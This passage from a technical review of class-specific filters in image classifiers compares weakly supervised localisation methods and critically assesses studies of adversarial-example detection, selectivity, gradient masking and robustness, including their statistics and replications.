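Since then, scores have risen more than tuning can easily explain. Most of the leading methods build on large pretrained models. GenPromp (2023), for example, combines the image generator Stable Diffusion with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs.

Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2025), in *TeD-Loc*, also use CLIP, which represents pictures and text as vectors that can be compared. The original CLIP locates objects poorly when each patch of a picture is compared with a class name such as "cat", because it learned to match captions with whole pictures, not patches. It gets 41.1% of boxes correct on ImageNet and 18.8% on CUB, both below the bump in the middle. TeD-Loc trains the vectors of patches on the object to match the vector for the class name, and trains a small classifier to separate object from background. It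 uses Grad-CAM maps of CLIP to estimate which patches lie on the object, so it still learns from class maps, although they are no longer the final output.

CLIP's vectors for similar classes lie close together, so Murtaza and colleagues separated the classes by making the vectors orthogonal before training. On CUB, this raised classification accuracy from 56.0% to 93.0%, but the share of correct boxes rose only from 97.7% to 98.7%. The effect on localisation could be larger in a more varied dataset, since every image in CUB shows a bird.

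*TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) starts from DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images. It leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains fewer than 800,000 new weights, which divide the image patches into object, background and "ambiguous". The class must be recognisable from the object patches and not from the background patches.

The table compares these methods with CAM and with BAS, a method for convolutional networks that trains a separate map of the object and limits its size.

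| Method | Main network | ImageNet, box alone | ImageNet, box and class | CUB, box alone | CUB, box and class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | VGG-16 | 59.0 | 42.8 | 55.1 | 41.1 |
| BAS | ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 57.5 | 95.4 | 76.8 |
| GenPromp | Stable Diffusion | 75.0 | 65.2 | 98.0 | 87.0 |
| TeD-Loc | EVA-L transformer | 75.6 | 70.0 | 98.7 | 91.7 |
| TriLite | DINOv2 transformer | 77.9 | 65.5 | 98.5 | 87.3 |

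Sabaghi and Oramas call TriLite's results state of the art, but they don't compare it with TeD-Loc. TriLite's boxes are more accurate on ImageNet, but TeD-Loc scores higher when the predicted class must also be correct, largely because it classifies better. On CUB, box scores are already close to the maximum.

The CAM row is the old, poorly tuned baseline. In Choe and colleagues' first study, tuned CAMs scored between 61.1% and 65.3% on ImageNet and between 62.1% and 73.2% on CUB, depending on the network. TriLite still beats the best of these by about 13 points on ImageNet and 25 on CUB.

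Much of that lead comes from pretraining. With the same added layers, TriLite scored 71.7% on ImageNet with a transformer trained on class labels, 73.2% with one trained on the same pictures without labels, and 77.9% with DINOv2. Replacing the three-way division with a split into object and background, and dropping the penalty on the background, lowered the score by only 1.4 points. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) similarly reports that DINOv2's attention maps outline objects better than those of CLIP or a transformer trained on labels.

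"Without box labels" is also now used more loosely. *Pro2SAM* (2025) needs no boxes for ImageNet or CUB, but it passes a rough map to Segment Anything, a model that learned to outline objects from a huge number of masks, which are far more detailed labels than boxes.

### Where convolutional class maps still compete

A plain CAM is no longer competitive on these benchmarks, but convolutional networks can still do well with extra training for localisation, as in BAS. On OpenImages, CAM has a PxAP of 58.0% and TriLite 73.3%. F-CAM, which trains a decoder on top of a CAM to produce a full-resolution map, reaches 72.1%. The comparisons in TriLite and TeD-Loc include neither PICNN nor a network with Liang and colleagues' gate, so it is unclear whether class-specific filters would narrow the gap.

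Research on convolutional class maps still continues. *Region-CAM* (2025) refines VGG-16's maps with features from earlier layers, but its results on ImageNet still depend on the cut-off. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses a VGG-16 CAM as one of two baselines on CUB and evaluates with Choe and colleagues' revised box score. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) presents a new kind of class activation map, mainly to explain a classifier's decisions. Its maps were more consistent on a convolutional network than on a transformer.

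Checks against a fixed position have been slower to spread. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) moves each box a model predicts to another part of the X-ray and measures how much of the score remains. Organs sit in much the same place in every patient, so a box in the usual position could score well on position alone. Even so, its authors knew of no earlier chest X-ray study with such a control.

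Class-specific maps can also distinguish objects of different classes in the same picture, which TriLite can't do. TriLite produces the same object map for every class, so in a photograph of a cat beside a dog it may mark both. Sabaghi and Oramas list this as a limitation and suggest class-specific maps as a next step. ImageNet and CUB hardly test this ability, because each picture has only one label.

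## Detection experiments with attacks known in advance

In most experiments on detecting adversarial examples, researchers take a trained classifier and leave it unchanged. They use a standard attack such as PGD to make an adversarial copy of each picture, run both versions through the classifier and record how its filters respond. Then they fit a detector to these records and test it on new pictures altered in the same way.

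The attack in such an experiment is designed only to fool the classifier. It makes no attempt to keep the filter responses normal, because the attacker is assumed not to know that there is a detector. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, call this setting "limited knowledge". Good results in this setting show that standard attacks leave detectable traces, but an attacker who knows about the detector may be able to avoid leaving them.

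In the easiest test in this setting, the detector is trained on the same attack it will face. In a harder one, it is trained on one attack and tested on another. Some detectors never see an attack during training and flag whatever looks unlike an ordinary picture.

### Critical routing paths

Liang and colleagues' detector builds on the routing-path experiments. In those experiments, Wang and colleagues used a gate on each filter to switch off as many filters as possible without changing the network's prediction for a picture. Each gate starts at 1 and can take any value from 0 to 10. The method doesn't use the true label, so it also works on pictures that the network misclassifies.

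In VGG-16, only about 13.5% of the filters ended up with a gate above zero. These filters seem to matter, because ImageNet accuracy fell by 34 percentage points when Wang and colleagues switched off the top 1% of them by gate value.

Wang and colleagues joined the gates from all layers into one list, about 4,000 numbers for VGG-16, and trained a classifier to tell the lists of ordinary pictures from those of adversarial ones. They tried three kinds of classifier, with 1, 5 or 10 training pictures from each ImageNet class. The AUROC was between 87.9% and 91.9%. An earlier detector had reached 84.7%, but they took that number from the earlier detector's paper, so the two tests may have differed.

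The results depend a lot on the network. In the *Supplementary Material* by Wang, Su and colleagues, the AUROC is 91% to 93% for ResNet-50 but only 72% to 78% for AlexNet. AlexNet has gates at five layers, while ResNet-50 has them at 16 places, so a detector has much less to compare in AlexNet. These figures come from a test set with only one picture per class, but a larger test on VGG-16 with 50 per class gave similar results, up to 92.9%.

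The attack was also rather easy to detect. It targeted random classes, which are usually unlike the original class. It took ten steps of 0.01 with no limit on the total change, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, it could change a pixel by as much as 0.1, about three times the limit Liang and colleagues used.

### Effective paths

Learning a separate set of gates for every picture is slow. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, timed it at 106 seconds per picture for AlexNet and 406 for ResNet-50. They proposed a faster method that doesn't learn gates.

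They start from the score of the predicted class and find the smallest set of inputs that accounts for at least half of it. Each input contributes its activation times its weight. If the score is 10 and the contributions are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first two are enough. They repeat this for each selected unit, back to the first layer. The connections they collect form the picture's effective path. Since a connection is either in the path or not, they can merge the paths of all correctly classified training pictures in a class into one path for that class.

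These class paths show that an ordinary network is already partly class-specific. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the paths of two digits overlapped by about 50% on average, measured as the number of connections in both paths divided by the number in at least one. The digit 1 overlapped least with the others, at about 35%, while 5 and 8 overlapped by 60%, probably because they look alike.

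To check a new picture, Qiu and colleagues calculate the share of its path in each layer that lies inside the predicted class's path. In LeNet, this share was almost always 100% for ordinary test pictures and mostly lower for adversarial ones. They also trace a path back from the class with the second-highest score. In an adversarial picture, this is often the original class, so the second path overlaps more than usual with that class's path. The detector is a weighted sum of these shares.

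On untargeted attacks, the AUROC was 85% to 86% for AlexNet and 88% to 89% for ResNet-50, but 82% for BIM, a multi-step version of FGSM. The AUROC was 94% for a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack on AlexNet. Qiu and colleagues think targeted attacks are easier to detect because they need larger changes. In their comparison, the weighted sum outperformed a random forest trained on routing paths for every attack except adversarial patches and random images.

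Extracting the path took 1.4 seconds per picture for AlexNet and 68 seconds for ResNet-50. It can be much faster, because most of the path is unnecessary. For AlexNet, the last three layers, which are fully connected, were enough for every kind of input except random images, so the convolutional filters added almost nothing. This is some evidence against the idea that a detector benefits from comparing early layers with late ones.

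### What a path contains

A path can be useful for detection without showing what the network relied on. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, pointed out that searching for the fewest units that preserve a prediction can select units that contributed nothing to the original prediction. Switching off one unit changes the inputs of later units, and some that were at zero can become active and end up in the path.

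To show how bad this can get, Khakzar and colleagues wrote an algorithm that looks for such paths. On VGG-16, about 69% of the units in its paths had originally been inactive, compared with about 8% for Wang and colleagues' method. Wang and colleagues' method seems to do fairly well because its gates start at 1, a choice they didn't discuss. With random starting values, its paths strayed much further from the originally active units.

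This means a path isn't a fully reliable record of how the network reached its prediction, so one should be a little careful with the explanation that an adversarial cat follows the cat's route early on and the car wheel's route later. It doesn't invalidate the AUROC scores, since a detector only needs gates that differ between ordinary and adversarial pictures.

### Subnetworks for whole classes

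The class-specific subnetworks that Wang and colleagues used for localisation also have gates on filters, but with one set for each class instead of each picture. A cat subnetwork is trained by adjusting the gates until it classifies pictures as cat or not cat the same way the full network does, while a penalty pushes the gates towards zero. Each round of training uses all the pictures of cats and an equal number of others. After five rounds, Wang and colleagues keep the version with the lowest loss among those that meet a fixed sparsity requirement.

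For detection, they use these subnetworks to improve an existing method based on the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far a picture's features are from a class average, relative to how much the features normally vary. If $f(x)$ is the feature vector of picture $x$, $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the features within classes, the score is

$$M(x) = \max_c \left[ -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c) \right]$$

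Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A picture that is 2 units from the cat average in the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. A picture only 1 unit away in the second feature has a squared distance of 1²/0.25 = 4, so it is less typical of cats. A low score means the picture is far from every class.

The original method computes the features with the full network, while Wang and colleagues use each class's subnetwork to estimate that class's average and the covariance. In both versions, a logistic regression trained on adversarial examples combines the scores from several layers. For the "unseen" columns below, Wang and colleagues trained it only on FGSM examples. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and the DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. All figures are AUROCs in per cent.

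| Data | Attack | Known attack, full network | Known attack, subnetworks | Unseen attack, full network | Unseen attack, subnetworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 99.59 | 99.17 | 98.91 | 99.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 91.53 | 91.91 | 78.06 | 82.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 95.85 | 96.88 | 93.90 | 95.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | BIM | 96.72 | 96.95 | 96.38 | 95.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | DeepFool | 83.93 | 82.44 | 81.95 | 77.80 |
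| CIFAR-100 | Carlini–Wagner | 91.65 | 94.41 | 90.96 | 92.56 |
| SVHN | BIM | 97.14 | 97.24 | 95.39 | 96.38 |
| SVHN | DeepFool | 95.46 | 95.82 | 72.20 | 78.75 |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | 92.13 | 93.63 | 86.73 | 91.09 |

The subnetworks improve detection in 14 of the 18 comparisons. They help in all six cases with the Carlini–Wagner attack, by 1.0 to 4.4 points. Results for unseen DeepFool attacks vary widely, with gains of 4.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.6 on SVHN but a loss of 4.2 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training pictures per class as CIFAR-10, which may make its subnetworks less reliable. The loss could also be due to chance, since Wang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs.

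Both versions of the detector in this experiment protect the same classifier, so the only intended difference is how they compute the features. The results suggest that looking at the features one class at a time can help a detector. The experiment doesn't test class-specific filters themselves, because the subnetworks come from an ordinary network.

### The class-specific gate and the random forest

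In the gate experiment, Liang and colleagues attacked two ResNet-20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, one standard and one gated. For each, they trained a random forest on the pooled activations from every convolutional layer. In the usual ResNet-20 design, that gives 688 numbers per picture, only 64 of them from the gated layer.

According to Liang and colleagues' appendix, PGD took seven steps and the Carlini–Wagner attack at most 100. The forests trained on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 pictures per class, and the test set had 100 per class. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over five repetitions.

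| Attack | Network | 500 per class | 1,000 per class | 2,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Standard | 4.76 | 4.60 | 4.15 |
| FGSM | Gated | 4.50 | 3.94 | 3.84 |
| PGD | Standard | 5.03 | 6.20 | 4.08 |
| PGD | Gated | 4.52 | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Standard | 7.33 | 6.76 | 6.46 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Gated | 7.03 | 6.18 | 5.87 |

The gated network has the lower error rate in all nine comparisons, but most of the gaps are small. With the largest training set, they are 0.31 percentage points for FGSM, 0.83 for PGD and 0.59 for Carlini–Wagner. The test set has 1,000 pictures. If each picture has one attacked copy, there are 2,000 inputs, and these gaps amount to about 6, 17 and 12 inputs.

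An error rate of 4% on 2,000 inputs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{2000}} \approx 0.0044$$

or about 0.4 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 0.6 points. In a single run, then, any of the three gaps could easily be chance.

Liang and colleagues don't explain what changed between the five repetitions, so it is unclear how much the repetitions help. If they drew new test pictures each time, the standard error of a difference falls to about 0.3 points. The PGD gap would then be hard to attribute to chance, the FGSM gap could plausibly be chance, and the Carlini–Wagner gap would fall in between. If they only retrained the forest and tested it on the same pictures, averaging removes the randomness of the forest, but the results still depend on which pictures were in the test set. They don't report the spread across the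 five runs, which would have helped settle this.

Neither kind of repetition included retraining the classifiers. Liang and colleagues apparently used one standard and one gated ResNet-20 throughout. Attacks on the gated network were easier to detect in all nine comparisons, which would be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they all involve the same two networks. Attacks on this gated network are probably slightly easier to detect than attacks on this standard one. But two standard networks trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much, so showing whether the gate is responsible would require training several networks of each kind.

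The standard network's error for PGD also changes oddly, rising from 5.03% to 6.20% when the training set doubles, then falling to 4.08% when it doubles again. More training data should not make a detector worse, so either the averages still contain noise of about a point or something went wrong in that run. The largest gain in the table, 2.25 points, depends on the 6.20% figure. If that error had been midway between the other two, the gain would have been about 0.6 points.

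The paper also doesn't make entirely clear what kind of attack the forests had to detect. In the main text, Liang and colleagues describe attacks with random target classes. In the appendix, they call the attacks "non-targeted" but explain how they chose the targets, so the attacks were probably targeted. This matters because untargeted attacks tend to end in a class similar to the original, and in such cases the routing-path experiments had shown little difference between the paths.

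The paper also doesn't report how many of the attacks succeeded. FGSM takes only one step, so it may have failed to move many pictures into their target class, or even out of their original one. If those pictures stayed in the test set, detecting FGSM's noise in them counted as a success for the forest even when the classifier made no mistake.

Finally, the forest used all the layers, so the improvement could have come from changes that gated training made to the earlier layers. Comparing it with a forest that used only the last layer, or every layer except the last, would have shown whether the improvement came from the class-specific filters.

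### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half of the inputs in these tests are adversarial. In most real uses, nearly all inputs would be ordinary, so even a low rate of false alarms would be a problem.

If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that flags 4% of ordinary pictures raises about 40 false alarms for each attack it catches, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. To raise only one false alarm per attack, it could flag only about 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

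The gate makes little difference on this scale. If the false-alarm and miss rates are equal, lowering the FGSM error from 4.15% to 3.84% reduces false alarms per attack caught from about 43 to 40. The true numbers could be quite different, because Liang and colleagues report only the combined error. A combined error of 4% could mean no false alarms and 8% of attacks missed, or no missed attacks and about 80 false alarms for each one caught.

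Some studies haven't measured false alarms. Ma and Ye (2025) re-examined AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. AmI strengthens the neurons associated with features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and flags a picture if this changes the prediction. Its published detection rates were between 85% and 98%, but the test set contained no ordinary pictures.

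With the default settings, Ma and Ye got detection rates of only 19% to 66%. To reproduce the published rates exactly, they had to choose a different value of one setting for almost every attack, which is an extreme case of knowing the attack in advance.

The same setting also affects false alarms. Ma and Ye ran AmI on the output of 6,705 Carlini–Wagner attacks, most of which had failed to fool the face recogniser. With the setting lowered from 60 to 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 pictures that had fooled the recogniser, so it would have had a perfect score on a test set of only successful attacks. But it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 pictures that hadn't fooled the recogniser. Ma and Ye count these as benign because the recogniser still identified the right person, although the attacks had altered the photographs.

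### SentiNet: finding the attack in the picture

The detectors so far use filter activations to decide whether a picture is adversarial. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) also uses them to locate the attack in the picture, combining the two uses proposed for class-specific filters. It is designed for attacks confined to one area, such as an adversarial patch. This is a sticker, often quite visible, that makes a classifier label almost any scene as, say, "toaster".

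In a photograph of a dog with such a patch, the Grad-CAM map for "toaster" should be brightest on the patch. According to a shorter version of *SentiNet*, the method isolates that area by keeping every position above 15% of the map's maximum. Part of this region may lie on the dog, so the method also runs the classifier on separate segments of the picture to find other likely classes, and subtracts their maps from the toaster map.

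The method next pastes the remaining region onto a set of clean pictures and counts how many the classifier now labels "toaster". A real toaster cut out of a photograph will rarely change the label of other pictures, but a patch made to work anywhere will change many. A large region could cause mistakes just by covering the object underneath, so the method replaces the region's content with something like random noise and repeats the test. If the classifier remains confident with the noise but not with the original content, the original content caused the mistakes.

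This gives two numbers for each picture, the count of changed labels and the classifier's average confidence with the noise. Chou and colleagues fit a boundary around the values for clean pictures and flag anything outside it, so they need no examples of attacks. Across patches and two kinds of attack that plant a hidden trigger in the network during or after training, the method caught 96.2% of attacks on average and passed 95.4% of clean pictures. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, these rates produce about 48 false alarms for each attack caught.

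Class-specific filters might make the first step more accurate. If toaster filters responded only to the patch and dog filters only to the dog, there would be less overlap to subtract. The published results come from ordinary networks, so this remains a guess. The method also can't detect the attacks in the other experiments, because those attacks change pixels all over the picture, so there is no single region to cut out.

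### Detectors from 2025

More recent detectors get better results from ordinary networks, some with very few filters. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, use paths with a single filter from each layer. To find a path for a class, they start with a random one and try 5,000 swaps of one filter for another, keeping each swap that makes the path detect more anomalies. They repeat this search until they have 21 paths per class.

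A picture's values on a path are the pooled activations of that path's filters. For each path, Zhao and colleagues fit a boundary around the values of ordinary training pictures in the predicted class, then take a vote across the 21 paths. This resembles the ideal use of class-specific filters, since it compares the picture's activations with those normal for its predicted class. But the filters come from ordinary training, and the search only selects the useful ones.

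On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was between 96.6% and 99.9% for five attacks on two networks. Zhao and colleagues also reran Qiu and colleagues' effective paths on the same networks. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on ResNet-44, effective paths had an AUROC of 86.7%, compared with 97.6% for the new paths. The choice of detector can therefore make a large difference. The gate's effect on the error rate, less than one percentage point, seems small beside it, although AUROC and error rate aren't directly comparable.

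These scores are probably somewhat too high. The ordinary pictures used to guide the search and to set the thresholds came from the test set. The search also used examples of all the attacks. When Zhao and colleagues limited the search to FGSM examples, the share of Carlini–Wagner attacks detected at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 85% to 31% on ResNet-44 and from 95% to 83% on VGG-16.

Yun and colleagues avoid this dependence by fitting their detector only on ordinary pictures. It tests whether a network's layers are consistent with each other. For each of several layers, they train a small network to reconstruct that layer's features from the last layer's features. If an attack changes late features without a matching change in earlier ones, the reconstruction should fail. The first score is highest when the reconstruction errors are concentrated in a few layers. A second score measures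 how much the prediction shifts, relative to the features, when the picture is slightly transformed.

They also measured directly how attacks spread through a network. They compared each picture with an altered copy and calculated how much the difference grew from one layer to the next. On average over 12 combinations of network and data set, 87.5% of attacked pictures had growth at some layer above a limit set from harmless changes such as cropping, flipping and random noise. Only 3.6% of harmlessly altered pictures exceeded that limit. These results support the idea that an attack makes early and late layers disagree, and show that the disagreement is already large without class-specific filters.

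On a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, the combined detector had AUROCs of 99.9% for FGSM and 96.0% for Square Attack, which needs no gradients. On ImageNet, it reached 97.6% for FGSM and almost 100% for PGD. It was weaker on the Carlini–Wagner attack, with 91.2%, compared with 95.5% for a detector that relies on a large external model.

Yun and colleagues set the threshold on one group of ordinary pictures and measured false alarms on another, which few of the other studies did. They aimed for a false alarm rate of 5% and got 5.6%. When they switched to a different kind of ordinary picture, the old threshold could flag far too many. Resetting it with pictures of the new kind returned the rate to 4.5–5.4%, so anyone using such a detector would need new ordinary pictures to reset the threshold whenever the kind of input changes.

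## Experiments that change or remove class-specificity

Gated training also changes the training schedule and, in the animal experiment, the learning rates, so a gated network may score higher than a standard one for reasons other than its class-specific filters. More direct evidence comes from removing class-specific filters from a trained network, or from training many networks that differ only in how class-specific they are.

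### Removing the filters of one class

Liang and colleagues removed filters from their two CIFAR-10 networks and checked which classes the networks could still recognise. In the gated network, they removed every filter with a gate above 0.5 for "plane". This was probably about six filters, because the network's 64 filters are split among ten classes with almost no sharing. The standard network has no gate, so they removed the 10% of filters with the highest average activation on planes, which is also about six.

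After the filters for planes were removed, the gated network failed to recognise planes, while the standard network still recognised them. Removing the filters for planes and a second class had a similar effect. Liang and colleagues show these results as confusion matrices and don't print the accuracies.

So the gated network relies on its plane filters, and no other filters can replace them. The gated path does not directly train for this dependence. It only requires the plane filters to be sufficient for recognising planes, which a network could achieve while keeping other filters that also recognise planes.

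The comparison with the standard network is less convincing. A filter's contribution to the "plane" score is its activation times its weight, but Liang and colleagues chose the standard network's filters by activation alone. For example, a filter with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.01 adds 0.05 to the score, while one with an activation of 1 and a weight of 1 adds 1. If they had removed the six filters that contributed most to "plane", the standard network might have failed as well.

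Relying on a few filters also makes a network fragile. If noise, blur or an attack disables six plane filters, the gated network loses most of its evidence for planes, whereas a standard network can still use the layer's other filters. The test was meant to show that class-specific filters make a network easier to interpret, but it also suggests that they make it less robust.

Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on more networks trained with PICNN, their method for making filters class-specific. On CIFAR-10, removing the filters assigned to a picture's class lowered the accuracy of a VGG-11 from 0.915 to 0.192. On the six PASCAL animals, it lowered the accuracy of a MobileNetV2 only from 0.928 to 0.844. Training for class-specific filters therefore doesn't always make them indispensable.

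### Turning selectivity up and down

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed class-specificity directly, without a gate. They measure it with a selectivity index. For each filter, let $\mu_{\max}$ be its average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average over all other classes. The index is

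$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

The class selectivity index is 0 for a filter that responds equally to every class and 1 for a filter that responds to only one. A filter whose average activation is 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

Unlike the mutual information score (MIS), the index is low for a filter that is active on everything except cats. But it can be high for a filter that responds to two classes. With ten classes, a filter that averages 3 on both cats and dogs and 0 on the other eight scores 0.8. With the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, such a filter would score 0.99.

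Leavitt and Morcos then add the average index over the network's filters to the training loss:

$$L = \mathrm{CE} - \alpha\, \overline{\mathrm{SI}}$$

A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity, a negative $\alpha$ penalises it, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary training. The term applies to layers throughout the network, while Liang and colleagues' gate applies only to the last convolutional layer.

This experiment is much better for finding causes than a comparison of one gated network with one standard network, because the same term can raise or lower selectivity, and one can check whether robustness changes with it. Leavitt and Morcos also trained 20 copies of each network (five for the larger ResNet50) from different random starts, so a lucky start is unlikely to explain the results.

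They tested two kinds of damage to the pictures, the first being ordinary corruption such as noise and blur. Lower selectivity raised accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures from 13.5% to 17%, a relative improvement of about a quarter, though the networks still misclassified most of the pictures. Higher selectivity made the networks more vulnerable. These results fit the concern about fragility, since a network that spreads its evidence over many filters should lose less when noise disturbs some of them.

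The second kind of damage, adversarial attacks, had the opposite result. Networks with higher selectivity were more robust to both FGSM and PGD. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the filters of a low-selectivity network take part more consistently in classifying different pictures, which gives an attacker more to exploit. In a high-selectivity network, a pixel's effect on a filter varies more across filters and pictures.

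The size of the adversarial benefit is hard to judge because Leavitt and Morcos show the accuracies under attack only in plots. The PGD attack may also have been very weak. It could change each pixel by up to 16/255, or about 0.063 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but each step changed a pixel by only 0.0001. Reaching the limit would therefore take 628 steps. The paper gives a number of steps, 40, only for a separate analysis of how attacks change the activations. If the accuracy tests also used 40 steps, a pixel could change by at most 0.004, or about 1/255 of the brightness range.

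If the accuracy tests used a similar number of steps, the attack never reached its budget of 16/255, and the tests measured robustness only to changes about a sixteenth of that size. The comparison still has some value, because changes that small can fool an ordinary network. But a network that resists them better may fail just as often as the others under an attack that uses the full budget.

### Gradient masking

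A network can also look robust because the attack can't find a good direction, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a pixel of 0.52 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives FGSM and PGD no direction to move in. But changing the pixel to 0.56 makes the classifier read 0.6 instead of 0.5, so an attacker who tries such changes directly can still fool it.

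Class-specific filters could hide weaknesses in a similar way. When a filter's output is cut off at zero, its gradient is zero too. If the cat filters all output zero on a picture of a truck, an attacker who wants the network to classify it as a cat can't use the gradient to activate them. The gradient shows only how to weaken the truck filters. A larger change to the picture might still activate the cat filters, but a gradient attack that takes tiny steps would find that change only by chance. Gradient attacks should miss such changes more often when the filters are more class-specific.

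Some results are warning signs of gradient masking. A black-box attack shouldn't succeed more often than a well-designed white-box attack with the same perturbation budget, since the white-box attacker could use the black-box method too. Accuracy should also fall to chance when the budget is large enough to turn every image into the same grey square. If an attack's success rate levels off before that, the attack is probably missing altered images that the model would misclassify.

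Leavitt and Morcos used transferred attacks to check for gradient masking. They made adversarial images using networks trained without the selectivity term, then tested the other networks on them, so the attacks didn't rely on the high-selectivity networks' gradients. When the changes to the images were large, the high-selectivity networks still did better than the low-selectivity ones, and they conclude that gradient masking does "not fully account" for the benefit.

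That wording means masking could still explain part of the benefit. Transferred attacks are also weaker than attacks designed for the network they are tested on, and how well they transfer depends on how similar the two networks are. The check makes it less likely that masking explains the whole benefit, but it doesn't show how much would remain under a strong direct attack.

### Two black-box attacks on the gated network

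Liang and colleagues also tested whether the gate itself makes a network harder to fool, using two attacks that don't need gradients. The single-pixel attack looks for one pixel whose colour can be changed to cause a mistake. The local search attack repeatedly changes small numbers of pixels. Both use the network's predicted probabilities to decide which changes to keep. These are the results in the published appendix:

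| | Standard | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 88.03% | 88.85% |
| Success of the single-pixel attack | 14% | 2% |
| Success of the local search attack | 15% | 2% |

The test probably used only 100 pictures per attack. Liang and colleagues don't give the number, but they print percentages to two decimal places, and all four success rates are whole numbers, which would be unlikely with 1,000 pictures. Even with 100 pictures, the difference between 14 and 2 successes is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of pictures. But there was only one network with the gate and one without, so the difference could come from these particular networks rather than from the gate.

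The accuracies without an attack, about 88%, are also puzzling. Liang and colleagues say they used the same ResNet-20s as in the detection experiment, but those networks had accuracies of about 92%. Perhaps they used different versions of the networks or prepared the images differently.

Both attacks are weak. They failed on about 85% of pictures even against the standard network, which PGD would normally fool almost every time by slightly changing all the pixels. A low success rate shows only that a particular search didn't find a mistake. It is also little evidence of robustness to attacks that change every pixel slightly, because a network that resists one large change may not resist thousands of small ones.

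Searching with probabilities can also fail for a reason similar to gradient masking. If the network gives "plane" a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, no small change appears to lower it, and the search has nothing to guide it. The gated network may well be more confident. Only a few filters are open for each class on the gated path, so they have to respond more strongly to produce the same score. In a related ResNet-20 with a fixed gate, the average activations appear to reach about 10, compared with 2.5 in the standard network. Larger activations don't guarantee larger scores, since the weights could be smaller, so comparing the networks' confidence would have been a useful check.

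Liang and colleagues guess that the robustness comes from an "increase of within-class distance" and a decrease in the distance between classes, but say this still needs to be verified. That would make classes easier to confuse, so they presumably meant the reverse.

### The gate in another group's hands

Guo and colleagues trained gated networks to compare with PICNN, and their results contradict the original results. All the networks in this table are ResNet-18s. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes, with only 5,000 labelled training pictures. The fourth column gives the accuracy when the network can use only the filters assigned to a class, and the fifth gives the accuracy when it can use only the other filters.

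| Data | Network | Accuracy | Assigned filters only | Assigned filters removed | MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.952 | 0.588 | 0.950 | 0.191 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gated | 0.830 | 0.505 | 0.659 | 0.132 |
| Six animals | Standard | 0.782 | 0.769 | 0.781 | 0.203 |
| Six animals | Gated | 0.781 | 0.686 | 0.666 | 0.148 |
| STL-10 | Standard | 0.895 | 0.778 | 0.894 | 0.148 |
| STL-10 | Gated | 0.888 | 0.373 | 0.699 | 0.115 |

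In the original experiments, the gate raised the MIS by about 40% on CIFAR-10 and the animals while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. Here it lowered the MIS on all three data sets, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 12 percentage points.

The two groups trained their CIFAR-10 networks quite differently. The right-hand column below gives Guo and colleagues' default settings, though they don't explicitly say they used these for the gated networks.

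| | Liang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
| Filters in the gated layer | 64 | 128 |
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained on ImageNet |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | Adam |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Batch size | 256 | 128 |

Any of these differences could matter. A pretrained network starts with filters that already serve many classes, which the gate has to undo, whereas filters in a randomly initialised network can specialise from the beginning. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues also started from ImageNet weights for the animals and found a higher MIS. The optimiser could affect the balance between the standard and gated epochs. Guo and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from their results which change was responsible.

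The training itself probably went wrong on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues' gated network was nine points less accurate than Liang and colleagues' gated ResNet-20, which is much smaller and was not pretrained. Guo's network also reached only 50.5% accuracy with the assigned filters alone, even though the gated path trains it to classify with those filters.

That last number is also some evidence that the label leak is not the cause. If the network had learned to infer the true label from the pattern of open filters, it should have classified almost perfectly whenever the true label set the gate. However, Guo and colleagues may have used predicted labels to choose the filters in this test, as they do in PICNN, which would make a leak harder to detect.

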